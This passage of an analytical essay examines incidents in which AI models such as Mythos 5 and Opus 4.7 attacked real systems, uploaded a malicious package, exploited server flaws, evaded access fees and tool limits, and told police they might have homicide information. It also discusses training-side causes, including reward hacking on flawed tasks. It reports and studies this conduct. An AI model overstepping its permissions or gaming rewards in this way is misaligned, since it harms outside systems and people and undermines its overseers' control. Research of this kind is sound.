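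Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew that the company was real and seems to have assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of reruns from the original transcript, and in about 67 percent when the researchers added a record showing that the company was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Both models attacked real systems, but a warning that the target was real would have done little to stop Opus 4.7.

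### Smaller incidents and unclear instructions

This kind of behaviour can also occur when a model is given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 such access. The model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In terms of the risk equation, the misconfiguration in the earlier tests explains the exposure, but the hazard was present in both those tests and this one.

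In October, Anthropic reported milder cases, most of them from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them purely by behaviour. Models exploited software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

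These categories are practical because a website's owner can repair the flaw, and a developer can block the link shorteners, without knowing how Anthropic trained its models. The rogue-AI list would be less helpful. It would label the police tip deceptive, which is true in the everyday sense but suggests that the model had something to hide from its overseers, when it may only have been trying to complete a form.

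In a Korean summary of the October report, Park (2026) writes that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as instructed. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of these cases. To that extent the fault lay in the instructions, which the inner-outer split doesn't cover. Park also reports a possible specification error. If imperfect training environments sometimes reward a model for getting around restrictions, the model may learn that workarounds succeed and use them elsewhere.

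### What an outsider would need to know

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika would expect, but several possible contributors, which don't all involve the same kind of error.

Some evidence points to bad rewards. Several training tasks on simulated websites had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and models responded by inventing data or guessing passwords, reasoning that nothing was real. Mythos 5 used this excuse for reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes. In a separate test, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game rewards attacked a simulated copy of the website Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. None of the ordinary Claude models did.

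On the other hand, milder biased reasoning fell from 3.4 percent of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0 percent near the end. Anthropic takes this as a sign that training did not consistently encourage it. That seems fair, but an average can fall while the behaviour becomes more common in a few flawed tasks. We also can't tell from the rates whether the episodes with biased reasoning earned high scores.

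A learned-goal error is possible even if every reward was correct. Many of the training environments were simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. Anthropic suspects that its models now tend to assume this whenever they are unsure. A model could have learned "don't harm real systems" or "do whatever finishes the task", and in a simulation with a fake internet the two might earn the same reward. CoinRun had a similar ambiguity, because the coin was always at the end of the level and an agent could be rewarded for learning to reach either one.

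Another contributor is harder to classify. Anthropic built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and one without, and released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this model averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

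Leaving these tasks out was a specification error if the objective includes the choice of training tasks, but if the objective is only the feedback the model received, their absence left room for a learned-goal error. The released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If it sometimes penalized questions the model should have asked, such as whether it had permission to attack a system, that was a specification error under either definition. Because the two original versions differed in both the training tasks and the penalty, comparing them can't separate the effects.

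To settle the origin, an outsider would first need to see how training scored the relevant episodes. If models that argued their way around a rule scored higher than those that stopped, the rewards were at least part of the cause. If they scored lower, or if the situation never came up, the outsider would need to know what the training tasks had in common, and whether any involved impossible goals or systems that might have been real. Copies of the model saved at different stages would show when the behaviour appeared.

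Even complete records might leave the cause uncertain, because developers change many things between models. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had meanwhile repaired or removed flawed tasks and expanded its alignment training, and either could explain the improvement. To find out which one did, someone would have to retrain the same model with only one of those changes.

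METR is investigating the four incidents independently and has access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. That should help it find out what the rewards favoured and what the training tasks left out. Retraining a model of this size would still require Anthropic's cooperation and a lot of computing power, whereas anyone who reads the published transcript can see that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository.
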